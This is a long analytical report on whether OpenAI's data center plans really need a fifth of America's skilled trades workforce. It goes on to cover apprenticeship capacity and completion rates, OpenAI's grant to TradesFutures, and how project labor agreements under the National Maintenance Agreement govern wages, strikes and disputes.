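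OpenAI has since arranged for much more capacity. In July it announced a 3.2 GW campus in Georgia, at a reported cost of $30 billion (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data*). The Ohio lease followed in August. In November, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply 457 MW over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). In July, OpenAI was also reported to have raised its forecast of spending on computing through 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). No target above 30 GW seems to be public, so 30 GW remains the best figure for late 2026.

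It is unclear how much of the 30 GW will be in the United States. Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030* describes the target as global, and OpenAI has a Stargate project in Abu Dhabi. If all of it were in the United States, OpenAI would have to add about 28 GW there from 2026 through 2030. The CSIS coefficients imply that this would employ 28,000 workers in an average year, or 62,000 if power plant construction is included. The 62,000 would be 3.5% of workers in the three trades, or 8% using the highest coefficient in the table.

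Some of this will be delayed or never happen. Besides giving up the Abilene expansion, OpenAI has paused a project in Britain over energy costs and dropped one in Norway, The Decoder reported. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* found that SB Energy, OpenAI's Ohio landlord, had contracts for nearly 9 GW, about 800 MW under construction, and no data centers in operation.

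### What the 20% might mean

The number is easiest to defend if it refers only to a few specialties. Lehane's letter mentions "specialized electricians", and a specialty can be small. For example, if 25,000 American electricians had the experience to wire a large AI data center, the 5,000 that OpenAI may need in an average year would be 20% of them. The same could be true of controls technicians or commissioning specialists, who test the finished systems. On that reading, though, OpenAI was wrong to extend the claim to the country's "current skilled trades workforce" in its blog post.

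The commissioned analysis may also have added up five years of work and divided by one year's workforce. For 30 GW with new power plants, the CSIS coefficients give 330,000 person-years, which is 19% of a workforce of 1.75 million. This is only a guess, since the letter mentions 10 GW, not 30, and the match depends on which trades are counted in the workforce. If it is right, OpenAI's projects would occupy about 4% of tradespeople at any one time, not 20%.

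If 10 GW needs 22,000 workers on average and twice as many at the peak, even the peak is 2.5% of the workers in the three trades. The share would reach 20% only if nearly all of OpenAI's sites were at their busiest in the same few months.

Demand for workers can reach 20% of the skilled trades more easily in a local area than nationally. In southern Ohio, 20% could well be an underestimate, since Pike County has about 27,000 residents, fewer than the number of construction jobs OpenAI expects on the campus. The same is true around Monroe, Louisiana, where Meta's project needs ten times as many workers as the IBEW local has members. A national percentage describes this problem poorly because the shortage in one county depends on how many people will travel there and for how long.

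The least charitable reading is that the 20% figure got mixed up with the rest of the letter. Lehane's target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year would employ 600,000 people continuously, at 6 person-years per megawatt. The United States added 51 GW in 2024, so about half of those workers would be additional. The true number would depend heavily on the mix of gas, solar and nuclear plants. But OpenAI's own data centers are a small part of that national program, and the 20% in the letter refers to the company's "own plans".

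None of these readings supports the March claim that the number of tradespeople has to grow by a fifth by 2030. BLS projects that the number of electricians will grow 9% from 2024 to 2034. Growth of a fifth by 2030 would be more than twice that in about half the time.

### Is there a shortage of construction workers?

Even if OpenAI needs only 1% or 2% of workers in the trades, those workers might not be available. OpenAI is competing for them with every other company building data centers, so their availability depends on the combined demand.

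CSIS concluded that the present system cannot meet even its low scenario "without decisive action", mainly because many construction workers retire in their late 50s and their replacements take years to train. They retire at that age because the work is hard on the body. The paper's figures for the share of workers aged 55 and over are inconsistent, with nearly a fifth in one passage and 25% in another, but either figure means that many experienced people will leave during the years when OpenAI wants to build. BLS already expects about 81,000 openings for electricians each year, and data centers add to demand in a market that already has to replace its retirees.

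Economists who are skeptical of claims of a general labor shortage point out that employers often say "shortage" to mean they can't find enough people at the wage they want to offer. If workers are scarce, employers bid against each other, pay rises faster than in other occupations, and more people enter the trade or move from other jobs. CSIS estimates that electricians with data center experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year, but a high wage alone doesn't show scarcity. Evidence of scarcity would be their pay rising faster than other electricians' pay, and CSIS gives no figures on that.

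AI companies can afford to bid for workers. The full union package for a pipefitter in Michigan is $80.18 an hour, or about $160,000 a year. If every worker on a site cost that much, 5 person-years per megawatt would come to $800 million per gigawatt. Stargate's original budget was $500 billion for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt, so on-site labor would be less than 2% of the total. Labor would be about 9% of the Georgia campus's $30 billion price, which is too low to include most of the computers. Doubling everyone's pay would be unwelcome to OpenAI and its partners but would not stop a project. A late opening leaves expensive chips idle, and CSIS puts the loss from a data center that sits unused for lack of electricians at hundreds of millions of dollars.

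Workers can also come from other kinds of construction. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in October 2025 that spending on new factories had fallen 2.5% that year while spending on data centers had risen almost 18%. An electrician or pipefitter who has worked on a chip plant already has much of the training needed for a data center. CSIS accepts that specialized workers are fairly mobile over time, but it worries about the short term, when a very large project starts in an area with few of them.

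The reported delays mostly have causes other than a shortage of workers. Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, drawing on reporting by Bloomberg and the AI critic Ed Zitron, said that roughly half of planned American data centers faced delay or cancellation because of rising costs and shortages of electrical components. Lehane himself wrote that critical equipment often takes more than two years to arrive. In September 2026, when OpenAI reportedly still felt very short of computing power, *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, an article by 鲍 and 张 on a Chinese financial news site, reported that Nvidia's chief executive had said supply met only about 70% of demand. The chip company Broadcom had said that land, power and building shells would determine when new capacity arrived. At OpenAI's New Mexico site, the problem was the energy supply.

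This evidence doesn't rule out labor shortages as a partial cause. A building shell can be late because there aren't enough ironworkers or because there isn't enough steel, and "rising costs" can include overtime and travel pay. Equipment delays also change when workers are needed. If transformers arrive a year late, the electricians who would have installed them go elsewhere, and the developer has to find a new crew later. When the backlog clears, several developers may need the same workers at once. For now, equipment and power seem to limit OpenAI's plans more than labor does nationally, with labor a serious problem in particular places and specialties.

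OpenAI's partners will probably get the workers they need, because they can pay for them. A hospital or school district in southern Ohio that needs an electrician in 2029 can't raise its offer nearly as easily. If there is a shortage, much of it may affect those customers instead of OpenAI, and counting delayed data centers would not measure that.

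## Can apprenticeships supply the workers in time?

An apprentice electrician who started union training in the fall of 2026 will normally finish in 2031, a year after OpenAI wants to have 30 GW of computing capacity. Apprentices work on real jobs throughout, so they add labor long before they qualify. But there are not many of them; the electricians' program nearest OpenAI's Michigan site takes 30 to 60 people a year from as many as 1,200 applicants.

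### From a preparatory course to journey level

Some recruits begin with a pre-apprenticeship course. NABTU's courses use the Multi-Craft Core Curriculum, or MC3, a general introduction to the building trades. NABTU's (2020) rules for local organizers require at least 120 classroom hours, including a 104-hour core that every program must teach. An earlier version, NABTU's *The Building Trades Apprenticeship Readiness Program Q and A* (2017), allotted 40 hours to basic construction math, 8 to the history of American workers, and a few to personal finance.

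Organizers can schedule the hours as they like. Workforce Solutions Gulf Coast's *Train for In-Demand Skilled Trades Careers* (2026) describes a free three-week course in Texas. The Community College of Rhode Island will teach 160 hours over four evenings a week, starting in January 2027. According to its *Ready to Build (MC3)*, the course costs $2,195 but is free for students who qualify for a grant or have a sponsor. Other programs also help students after classes end, such as the 130-hour class in Working Partnerships USA's *Course Information*, which comes with a year of coaching on applications, tests, interviews and keeping the job.

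Finishing the course does not guarantee admission to an apprenticeship, and NABTU requires every program to state this on its application form.

Recruits apply for an apprenticeship through a joint apprenticeship and training committee (JATC), which a local union and its contractors run together. In Washtenaw County, where OpenAI's Michigan site is, electrical applicants go to the committee of IBEW Local 252. Ann Arbor Electrical JATC's *Commercial Electrical Apprenticeship Local Union 252* lists the requirements: a high school diploma or equivalent, a passing grade in algebra, a driver's license, and residence in the local's territory for the past year. So someone who moves to Saline for the data center can't start training there right away. The committee tests applicants on algebra and reading, but not on anything electrical, and interviews those who pass. Anyone it turns down after an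 interview stays on a list for two years.

The apprenticeship itself takes five years. The Local 26 JATC, the training committee for the Washington, D.C., area, publishes its schedule in *Inside Wireman 'A' Apprenticeship Program*. Apprentices complete 8,000 hours on the job and 800 in class. They attend class one day every two weeks for the first four years and one night a week in the fifth. The committee moves each apprentice to a new contractor every year so that they see different kinds of work. Apprentices earn a percentage of the journey-level wage, which was $59.50 an hour from June 2025, and that percentage rises as they complete hours and schooling.

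| Hours worked so far | Share of journey-level wage | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 45% | $26.78 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 47% | $27.97 |
| 2,000 to 3,500 | 50% | $29.75 |
| 3,500 to 5,000 | 60% | $35.70 |
| 5,000 to 6,500 | 70% | $41.65 |
| 6,500 to 8,000 | 80% | $47.60 |
| After graduating | 100% | $59.50 |

At these rates, an apprentice earns about $287,000 over the 8,000 hours, plus benefits. Wages in Michigan are lower. The Ann Arbor program has advertised a starting wage of $22.43 an hour, and pay in Detroit rises from $22 an hour to more than $50 by graduation, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Trade Up* (2025). The State of Michigan (2026) found that people who completed a registered apprenticeship in 2024, in any occupation, had a median wage of $89,260 a year later, compared with $48,300 for all workers in the state.

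The wage steps also give a rough idea of how much work apprentices do. Unions and contractors bargain over them, so they don't measure output, but contractors presumably wouldn't pay 70% of the full rate to someone who mostly watched. An apprentice in Washington earns an average of 60% of the journey-level wage over the term. If output is proportional to pay, five years of apprenticeship provide about as much work as three years from a qualified electrician, with most of it coming toward the end.

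Local 26 JATC's *Inside Wireman 'A' Apprentice* calls the group that was to begin in the fall of 2026 the "Class of 2031". People who take a preparatory course first will usually finish later. A student in Rhode Island's January class could start an apprenticeship in the fall of 2027 and finish in 2032, the year OpenAI expects its Ohio campus to be complete. That student could work on data centers for several years as an apprentice, but could not run a crew on one until most of the currently planned sites were finished.

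### How many apprentices finish?

Many apprentices never reach journey level. Economists Russell Ormiston and Cihan Bilginsoy cleaned up the Labor Department's error-ridden apprenticeship records for a book and tracked people who started construction apprenticeships between 2010 and 2016. The Economic Policy Institute's *Measuring diversity in construction apprenticeship programs* gives their results. By the end of 2021, 45.0% of men and 37.6% of women had finished in programs that unions and contractors run jointly, compared with 34.2% of men and 23.4% of women in nonunion programs.

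Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. The Oregon Legislature's *Constructing a Diverse Workforce* looked at people who entered Portland-area programs between 2011 and 2015, in trades with both union and nonunion programs. A paper for the Labor Department used data from 2019 to 2022. HR Dive reported that the paper, by a University of Illinois professor, covered 2.8 million apprentices in all industries. MCAA, an association of mechanical contractors that promotes joint programs, gives the paper's results for construction in *New White Paper Confirms Value of Jointly Trusteed Apprenticeship Programs in Construction* (2025).

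| Construction apprentices | Finished, union programs | Finished, nonunion programs |
|---|---|---|
| Men who started in 2010–2016 | 45.0% | 34.2% |
| Women who started in 2010–2016 | 37.6% | 23.4% |
| Portland area, started in 2011–2015 | 58% | 36% |
| National, 2019–2022 | 56% | 46% |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. The electricians' apprenticeship takes five years and the window covers only four, so the figures can't show what share of a single starting class finished.

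*Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States* (Srikanth, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports a lower completion rate of about 25%. Of the 335,212 apprentices in the study, who started between January 2013 and June 2023, 24.8% had finished by the end, 40.1% had left and 35.0% were still training. Many of those still training will finish, so 25% is too low as a forecast. Among those whose apprenticeships had ended, 38% had completed them.

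In the study, a fifth of apprentices left in the first year. The odds of leaving were 1.77 times as high for nonunion apprentices as for union ones, after adjusting for trade, region, age, sex, race and education. They were 1.41 times as high for Black apprentices as for white ones. Electricians were among the most likely to stay, and only elevator constructors had clearly lower odds of leaving.

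Union programs may keep more apprentices partly because they offer steadier work and higher pay on completion. When one contractor runs out of work, a joint committee can place an apprentice with another, whereas a nonunion apprentice may depend on a single employer. MCAA's *New Research Shows the Value of Joint Apprenticeship Training* (2024), a summary of Ormiston and Bilginsoy's book, reports median wages on completion in the six largest trades of $34.15 an hour for union graduates and $20.70 for nonunion ones. But union programs can also be more selective. A committee that picks 60 people from 1,200 will probably end up with unusually determined apprentices, and the studies can't fully adjust for that, so the true effect of union training is likely smaller than the gap in the table.

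If the Ann Arbor program does as well as the union programs in these studies, a class of 60 will produce roughly 25 to 35 electricians, and a class of 30 about half as many. The companies at the Michigan site expect it to need 2,500 construction workers across all trades.

There is much less evidence on the preparatory courses. NABTU does not appear to publish a national figure for how many students go on to an apprenticeship. *NABTU's Dr. Tom Kriger on Trades Futures and the Apprenticeship Boom*, from America's Work Force Union Podcast, puts enrollment at 7,500 students a year. Srikanth and colleagues started with about 600,000 people who had entered construction apprenticeships over ten and a half years, or 57,000 a year. Around 70% of apprentices are in union programs, which implies about 40,000 union entrants a year, and probably more now. Even if every student entered a union apprenticeship,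 they would make up fewer than one in five new union apprentices.

### Are enough people in training?

Enrollment is rising quickly. Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), which represents open-shop companies, estimated that registered construction apprenticeship programs had about 324,000 participants in fiscal 2025 (Construction Executive, *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Program Enrollment Up 60%, Growing Faster Than Unions*, 2026). Its estimate for the year before was 290,000 (Walls & Ceilings, 2025). Eight states reported incomplete data for 2025, so both the total and the 12% growth are approximate. In Michigan, the number of apprentices in all occupations rose 11.6% in 2025, to a record 23,200.

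Participation in nonunion programs rose by 60% from 2020 to 2025, compared with 21% in union programs. But nonunion programs started from a much smaller base, and ABC's figures imply that union and nonunion programs each added a little under 40,000 apprentices. Even so, ABC, which has an interest in the comparison, credits nonunion programs with the vast majority of the growth. Union programs still had 69% of apprentices in 2025.

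The number of people completing construction apprenticeships has barely changed. Associated Builders and Contractors put it at just under 40,000 in fiscal 2024 and 40,000 in 2025, across all construction trades nationwide. Electricians alone have about 81,000 job openings a year, so apprenticeships can't be the only way into the trades. Many people learn on the job without a registered program, but they are less useful to OpenAI's partners if those partners hire through union halls, which generally want proof of skill before sending someone out at the full rate.

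CSIS estimated that apprenticeship programs would have to grow by at least 50% by 2030 to meet demand in its high scenario. At 12% annual growth, enrollment would reach that level in under four years. But most of the additional apprentices would still be in training in 2030, and about half might never finish.

### Why programs don't admit more people

Ann Arbor's electrical apprenticeship program receives 20 to 40 applications for each place. Chris Parks, who directs the training, said in FOX 47 News' *Electrical apprenticeship demand grows as industry expands* that he turns people away because he has limited space, staff, and jobs to put apprentices in. In San Francisco, the electricians' program would test only the first 1,000 applicants, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, Local 6*.

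CSIS considers the shortage of instructors the most acute of these limits. Electricians with data center experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field, while teaching jobs often pay $50,000 to $70,000 with little chance of overtime. A data center boom worsens the shortage because it raises field pay just as programs need more teachers. Instructors also have to know equipment that many experienced electricians have never worked on, such as high-density power systems.

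CSIS attributes instructors' low pay to the way public education funds teaching. That explanation probably fits community colleges better than union training centers, whose money comes from contractors' hourly contributions. The centers' union and contractor trustees could raise instructors' pay without a school board's permission, though they would have to take the money from something else or bargain for a larger contribution.

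Training facilities are also expensive. CSIS put the cost of one with high-voltage equipment and mock-ups of liquid cooling systems at $5 million to $10 million. Not every local needs one, since a first-year apprentice can learn to bend conduit almost anywhere. These facilities matter more for teaching qualified electricians to work on data centers, which takes far less time than training a beginner.

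CSIS also attributes some dropouts to low starting wages. In expensive cities, first-year pay may not cover rent. An apprentice in Washington who works 1,600 hours in the first year, a fifth of the required total, earns about $43,600.

There is a shortage of jobs for apprentices, although everyone involved describes a shortage of workers. Each apprentice needs a contractor to pay them and a qualified electrician to supervise them. Model standards for another 8,000-hour program, on the website of the U.S. Department of Labor (2026), allow one apprentice per journey-level worker on a site. Local 252 has more than 800 members and, at its current intake, probably fewer than 300 apprentices. Under a one-to-one rule it could supervise many more, though its own agreement may be stricter.

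Long-term work is harder to find. "Jobs are necessary before we're gonna bring somebody into an apprenticeship," Parks said, adding that the program also looks three to four years ahead. The Michigan data center will need construction workers for about two years, less than half the length of an apprenticeship, so it can't justify a much larger class by itself.

### OpenAI's training plans and its grant

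Before the partnership, OpenAI's training plans were mostly about teaching people to use AI. In *AI at Work* (October 2025), OpenAI promised to help 10 million Americans improve their AI skills by 2030 through certifications that would test how well people use ChatGPT. A jobs platform would match people with these skills to employers. OpenAI also wanted towns to set up "AI Talent Hubs", where employers, unions, colleges and apprenticeship programs would plan training together. It suggested that local workforce boards or nonprofits could act as hubs, with money from existing government programs, employers and AI companies.

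OpenAI planned to connect its data center sites to the certifications and the jobs platform in 2026, beginning in Abilene, Texas. This might help someone in Abilene get an office job, but it would not train electricians. The document's closest proposal to construction training is to add AI lessons to trade school courses. The document came out in the same month as Lehane's letter about needing 20% of the skilled trades workforce, but OpenAI's training plans did not address the shortage of tradespeople it was warning about.

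The grant to TradesFutures does address it, on a very small scale. Divided equally, OpenAI's $300,000 a year comes to about $1,100 for each of the 270 preparatory programs that NABTU (2026) counts, or $40 for each of 7,500 students.

The money would go further if it were spent in a few places. At Rhode Island's price, $300,000 pays for about 137 students a year, or nearly seven classes of 20. In 2017, for example, with a $9 billion project coming to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the state's building trades and several contractors asked NABTU to help set up a preparatory course. According to a U.S. Department of Labor list of grant recipients, they have since held classes of about 20 whenever there was demand, and were on their ninth class in 2023. That is around 180 people in six years, and OpenAI's grant could pay for a similar effort in several places at once.

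Whether the course would produce more electricians depends on the location. Around Ann Arbor, it would not add places to the program, so another hundred well-prepared applicants would mostly compete with the 1,200 who already apply. The course could still change who gets in, since a student who has just spent 40 hours on math has a better chance on an algebra test. It might also reduce dropout by showing people what the work is like before they commit, and it could greatly help a young person in Saline who didn't know how to apply.

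The case for a preparatory course is better in rural areas. David Long, president of the National Electrical Contractors Association, told the BlackRock summit in March that places with many data center projects and few journey-level workers need more training, ENR reported. Pike County, Ohio, fits that description. If a union local there has jobs to offer and too few qualified applicants, a preparatory course could fill openings that would otherwise stay empty.

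OpenAI could also have paid for instructors. CSIS's figures suggest that instructors earn roughly $30,000 to $50,000 a year less than they would in the field, so $300,000 would close the gap for six to ten of them for a year. In a program like Ann Arbor's, where staffing is one of the limits, a few more teachers might allow a noticeably larger class if there were also enough space and work. That would probably increase the supply of electricians more than spending the same money on recruitment, although TradesFutures would be an odd organization to fund it through, since its job is to bring applicants to apprenticeship programs.

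Neither side appears to have reported how TradesFutures has spent OpenAI's money so far. For an earlier federal grant, the nonprofit planned a marketing campaign aimed at women, people of color, Native Americans, veterans and people with criminal records, along with MC3 courses that local branches of the Urban League would help run, support services for students, and help with apprenticeship applications (U.S. Department of Labor, 2023). OpenAI's money may just pay for more of this. Google's charitable arm also funds TradesFutures, and Microsoft worked with NABTU and TradesFutures to build an AI tool that answers parents' and students' questions about getting into an apprenticeship.

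### Faster ways to find workers

A developer that needs 500 electricians next spring can't wait for new apprentices to finish training. It has to get local electricians to work more hours or bring in others from elsewhere.

Overtime is the quickest way to add labor. Under the 2026 rates of IBEW Local 11 (2026) in Los Angeles, electricians earn double time after 10 hours on a weekday or Saturday, so the last two hours of a 12-hour day cost the contractor as much in wages as four ordinary hours. A night shift is cheaper per hour, at 31.4% above the normal wage, and an evening shift costs 17.3% extra. But those shifts need additional electricians, which is a problem if the union hall has none left to send. The contractor pays the premium first and tries to pass it on to the developer, and how much of it reaches Oracle or OpenAI depends on their contracts. Many electricians want the money, but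 months of 12-hour days are exhausting, and tired people are more likely to make mistakes around high voltage.

Unions usually bring in travelers, members of other locals, for big jobs. Contractors short of workers often add a daily allowance for food and lodging; otherwise, travelers pay for a campground or motel out of the same hourly wage everyone else earns. Travelers also leave their home areas with fewer workers. A small contractor in Kentucky whose electricians have gone to Ohio for the overtime has to raise pay or turn down work.

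Electricians can also move over from housing. The Ann Arbor program guarantees an interview to anyone who has worked 4,500 hours as a union residential electrician. Those who get in still have to complete an apprenticeship, but they arrive with more than two years of experience, and homebuilders lose them just as they have become useful. CSIS argued that moving workers around can't meet national demand on the scale it projects. That is right for the whole AI industry over several years, but OpenAI alone needs perhaps 1% or 2% of the workers in the main trades, and moving workers could be enough to supply them. Homebuyers would face higher prices and longer waits as a result.

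With prefabrication, a workshop near Baltimore could assemble electrical equipment for a data center in another state, and its electricians could work indoors on a regular schedule without traveling away from home. The contractor has to pay for the workshop in advance and needs enough orders to keep it busy. Union locals near the data center lose those hours, and presumably the training contributions that go with them. A town that approved the data center partly for the construction jobs gets fewer of them.

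Immigration is the slowest of these options, but for someone already qualified abroad it is still faster than a five-year apprenticeship. CSIS recommended "reasonable immigration solutions" for the short run, with bridge courses to get foreign-trained tradespeople into licensed jobs. It also recommended that states recognize each other's licenses, which would also help American tradespeople who travel for work. All of this requires government action, so a developer with a 2028 deadline can't count on it. Immigrants would probably bear much of the cost, through fees and months of lower pay while they wait for a license.

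## What does a binding union construction agreement contain?

Workers' wages come from contracts between union locals and contractors, not from OpenAI's memorandum with NABTU. On a large site, a project labor agreement (PLA) often adds a common set of working rules for all the trades. The Michigan site has one, based on a set of standard contracts called the National Maintenance Agreement (NMA).

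### Why a large site needs one agreement

Without a project labor agreement (PLA), each trade works under its own contract. A job that needs eight local unions needs eight contracts, according to *The National Maintenance Agreements* by the National Maintenance Agreements Policy Committee (NMAPC). The committee is the joint body of unions and contractors that runs those agreements. One trade may start at 7:00 and another at 8:00, or one may have a holiday while the others work. If the crane operators are off, ironworkers waiting for steel can't do much.

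The contracts also expire on different dates, and a union whose contract has expired can strike. If 14 locals each have a three-year contract and the expiry dates are spread evenly, about nine contracts will expire during a two-year job. Any of those nine locals could then stop its part of the work, and the other trades would soon have nothing to do.

Under a project labor agreement (PLA), unions accept common rules and promise not to strike, and contractors give the work only to firms that accept the agreement. For example, under New York City's *2021 DEP Renovation PLA Notice to Bidders* (2021), any contractor that bids agrees that the PLA will bind it and its subcontractors at every level. Subcontractors must sign a "letter of assent" before starting work.

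### Signing before hiring

In most American industries, an employer can't sign a contract with a union until a majority of its workers support that union. This rule doesn't suit construction, because a contractor needs to know its labor costs when it bids, often months before it has a crew. The crew may also be gone before the government could hold a union election.

In 1959, Congress added Section 8(f) to the National Labor Relations Act, an exception that lets construction employers sign "pre-hire" agreements with unions before hiring anyone. Another exception, in Section 8(e), lets them agree to subcontract work at the site only to companies with union agreements. Otherwise, an employer's promise to a union not to do business with nonunion firms is generally illegal.

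Both exceptions are for employers in the construction industry. Walbridge clearly qualifies, but OpenAI probably doesn't, since it only uses the finished building. If OpenAI promised NABTU to rent only from developers that hire union contractors, a court might well refuse to enforce the promise. That may be one reason the March statement is so vague about union hiring. OpenAI can still adopt its own policy of preferring such developers.

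### Bringing a site under the National Maintenance Agreement

The NMA is a set of 14 nearly identical contracts, one for each building trades union. A contractor and a national union sign each contract, and the national union's signature binds its locals. The electricians' version of NMAPC's *National Maintenance Agreement* (2012) took effect in January 2012. NMAPC can revise the text by majority vote, so the terms, especially the dollar amounts, may have changed since.

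A contractor that signs the NMA must file a "site extension request" for each location where it wants to use the agreement, and the national union can accept or refuse. A contractor that is behind on its fees or benefit contributions can't use the system until it pays. Contractors must also make sure that their subcontractors have signed and have permission for the site. If a contractor gives work to a company outside the system, any of the unions can file a grievance and seek damages for lost wages and benefits.

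The owner, who is the contractor's customer, doesn't sign NMAPC's *National Maintenance Agreement* (NMA). A preface to the general version (2012) lists what NMAPC expects of owners, such as giving work to NMA contractors and checking that they have approval for the site, but an owner that ignores the list hasn't broken a contract. Under the standard text, a company like Oracle can therefore benefit from the NMA without taking on enforceable duties.

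Once the union approves a site, the NMA overrides the local contracts, but those contracts still set wages. An electrician earns the current rate of the local union where the site is, and the contractor pays into that local's health, pension and training funds. If the local wins a raise, its members at the site get it too.

Contractors hire through the local hall. If the hall can't fill a request within 48 hours, not counting weekends and holidays, they can hire from any source. New hires have to join the union within eight days, which gives the union some protection against losing its market as the Baton Rouge local did. In states with "right-to-work" laws, such as Texas, employers can't require membership, and the NMA's membership clause does not apply.

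### The ban on strikes

Under the NMA, unions may not strike, picket or slow down work for any reason, and contractors may not lock workers out. Members must also cross other people's picket lines to get to work. If a local's contract expires and its members strike elsewhere in the area, those at the NMA site keep working at the old rate until the local and its contractors agree on a new one.

If workers walk out anyway, the contractor can call in an arbitrator, who has to hold a hearing within 24 hours and rule within three hours of its end. The arbitrator decides only whether a walkout happened, not whether the workers had a good reason. The union then has to order the workers back to work. If they miss the next scheduled shift and the union hasn't made a real effort to get them back, it owes the site's owner $10,000, plus $10,000 for each further shift. A contractor that refuses to end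 a lockout pays the union the same amounts. Strikers can lose their jobs, and the contractor can't rehire them on the project for at least 90 days.

A fine of $10,000 a shift is tiny on a multibillion-dollar project, so a court order is probably the stronger deterrent. The unions agree in advance that a court can issue a temporary order without hearing their side, and a union that defied it would risk much larger fines for contempt.

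The ban has two exceptions. When a contractor falls behind on benefit payments and doesn't pay within three business days of a legal notice, the union may withdraw its members, though it may not picket. When a local contract expires, the union may also strike against contractors that take part in bargaining over it, as long as the strike doesn't interrupt the other trades. Large contractors often help negotiate local contracts, so the second exception could significantly weaken a customer's protection unless the national union agrees to waive it.

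### Hours, holidays and crews

The NMA's normal week is five eight-hour days. Many of the savings for contractors come from its lower premiums for work outside those hours. The table compares these premiums with the 2026 rates of IBEW Local 11 in Los Angeles, an expensive local for overtime and night work.

| Type of work | NMA, 2012 text | Local 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evening shift | $2.00 an hour extra | 17.3% extra |
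| Night shift | $2.25 an hour extra | 31.4% extra |
| Saturday, after 10 hours | Time and a half | Double time |

The NMA's evening premium is only 4% for an electrician who earns $50 an hour, so a developer that wants to build around the clock would save a lot of money. On Sundays and holidays, workers get the local overtime rate, up to double time.

A contractor can also schedule four ten-hour days at the ordinary rate. Under a local contract that requires time and a half after eight hours, the same week would cost 44 hours' pay instead of 40. When bad weather stops work, the contractor can use Friday as a makeup day at the ordinary rate, but workers can decline without penalty if they say so on Thursday.

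All the trades observe the same seven holidays, and workers are paid for them only if they work. The contractor decides how many people it needs to do a task safely. It has to guarantee a full week's pay to only one foreman per trade on each shift. It doesn't have to pay for travel or lodging, though it may choose to when it needs workers from outside the area.

The Boilermakers union advertises that the NMA program can reduce labor costs by at least 16%, without explaining the calculation. If on-site labor costs $800 million per gigawatt, as estimated from Michigan pipefitters' pay, a 16% cut would save about $130 million. That is a lot of money for a contractor but about 0.3% of a $50 billion project.

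### The first meeting and later disputes

Before work starts, the contractor must hold a conference with the unions. The contractor notifies every national union and the area's building trades council, then states in writing which trade will do each task. A contractor that skips the conference must pay $500. For jobs of less than five working days, phone calls or emails are enough.

The assignments matter because the trades compete for work. For instance, a cooling unit might arrive at a data center on a steel frame with pipes, ducts and wiring already attached. Pipefitters, sheet metal workers and electricians could each claim the job of installing it.

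In such a dispute, work continues as the contractor assigned it. The national unions and the contractor have five working days to settle it, after which any of them can take it to an umpire. The umpire holds a hearing within seven working days and decides within three days of closing the case, so the process should take about three weeks. Each party may send one representative, and outside lawyers may not take part. The umpire looks first for an existing agreement between the unions, then at trade practice and local custom, and considers cost and efficiency only if none of these settles the question. The decision applies only to that job, the winner gets no back pay, and the loser pays the umpire.

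Other grievances, such as a claim for missing overtime, go through more steps. The worker's union steward first raises the problem with the contractor's supervisor. If they can't agree, officials from the local union take it up, followed by officials from the national union. The grievance then goes to the NMAPC committee, which has equal numbers of labor and management members. If the committee can't decide, an outside arbitrator makes a binding ruling.

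### Why the unions accept these terms

The unions gave up strikes and local premiums to win work they might otherwise have lost. In the early 1970s, steel companies were considering whether to give mill maintenance to their own employees, who belonged to the Steelworkers union and cost less. To compete for this work, the Ironworkers and their contractors wrote the first NMA and signed it in May 1971. An older maintenance agreement required a customer to provide at least a year's work, although rebuilding a blast furnace took only a few months. The NMA had no minimum. The other building trades joined over time, and the electricians were the last to join, in 1986.

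The strike ban took its present form in 1996, after contractors complained that a single local could halt a project. In exchange, the unions got the umpire system for disputes over work assignments. They also get contributions to their funds, and work for signatory contractors at every level of subcontracting. Contractors give up the freedom to hire whichever crew or subcontractor is cheapest.

The closest precedent for a deal like OpenAI's dates from 1988, when the American steel industry was struggling. The unions accepted a 10% wage cut, and four steel companies agreed to use the NMA for all their modernization projects. The deal lasted until 1991. Unlike the steel companies, OpenAI has made no public commitment to use union labor on all its sites, and the unions have not publicly offered it a discount.

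### How a maintenance agreement covers new construction

Contractors have used the NMA, despite its name, to build factories and power plants from the ground up. The text is confusing about new construction because it covers "industrial construction" along with maintenance and repair, but a later clause excludes work "of a new construction nature" and leaves that to the ordinary building agreements.

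An addendum can solve the problem. Since 1996, the unions on the committee have been able to change the terms for a single project, by majority agreement, to make a contractor more competitive or meet a customer's needs. The Michigan agreement probably relies on this power. Oracle calls it a project labor agreement "executed under" the NMA, and Related Digital, the developer, is a party to it. The standard NMA provides for only two parties, a contractor and a union, so the Michigan parties must have signed something in addition to it. They don't appear to have explained how they dealt with the exclusion.

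NABTU also has a contract for new projects, the *National Construction Agreement* (2023), under which contractors don't have to sign any other local or national agreement. NABTU's *National Construction Agreement Bulletin #7* (2026) requires every contractor and subcontractor on an approved project to sign a letter of assent before starting, with some exceptions for specialized work. But only members of the North American Contractors Association can use this agreement, according to the United Union of Roofers, Waterproofers and Allied Workers' *Special Agreements*. The NMA is open to any contractor the unions accept, and more than 2,000 had signed it by 2011, so it is probably more practical for a site with dozens of subcontractors.

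### What PLAs do to cost and speed

Much of the research on PLAs concerns public projects, and the most detailed recent evidence is from Los Angeles. In 2016, voters there approved Proposition HHH, a $1.2 billion bond to build 10,000 homes for homeless people. Two years later, the city approved a PLA for projects with 65 or more homes. Ward studied the results for the research institute RAND in *The Effects of Project Labor Agreements on the Production of Affordable Housing* (2021).

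Many developers seem to have kept their buildings small to avoid the PLA. KFI AM 640's *RAND Report Says Labor Agreement Lowers Amount of Homeless Housing Produced* (2021) reported that 45% of the projects had 50 to 64 homes, compared with about 10% of other housing. HeySoCal's *RAND reports LA labor agreement lowers amount of homeless housing* (2021) cited Ward's estimate that the city could have funded 800 more homes without the PLA. The California Housing Consortium's *This week in affordable housing news* put the extra cost at roughly $43,000 per home. It also wrongly attributed "thousands" of lost homes to the hiring rules. The entire shortfall was about 2,700 homes, and Ward's estimate accounts for less than a third of it.

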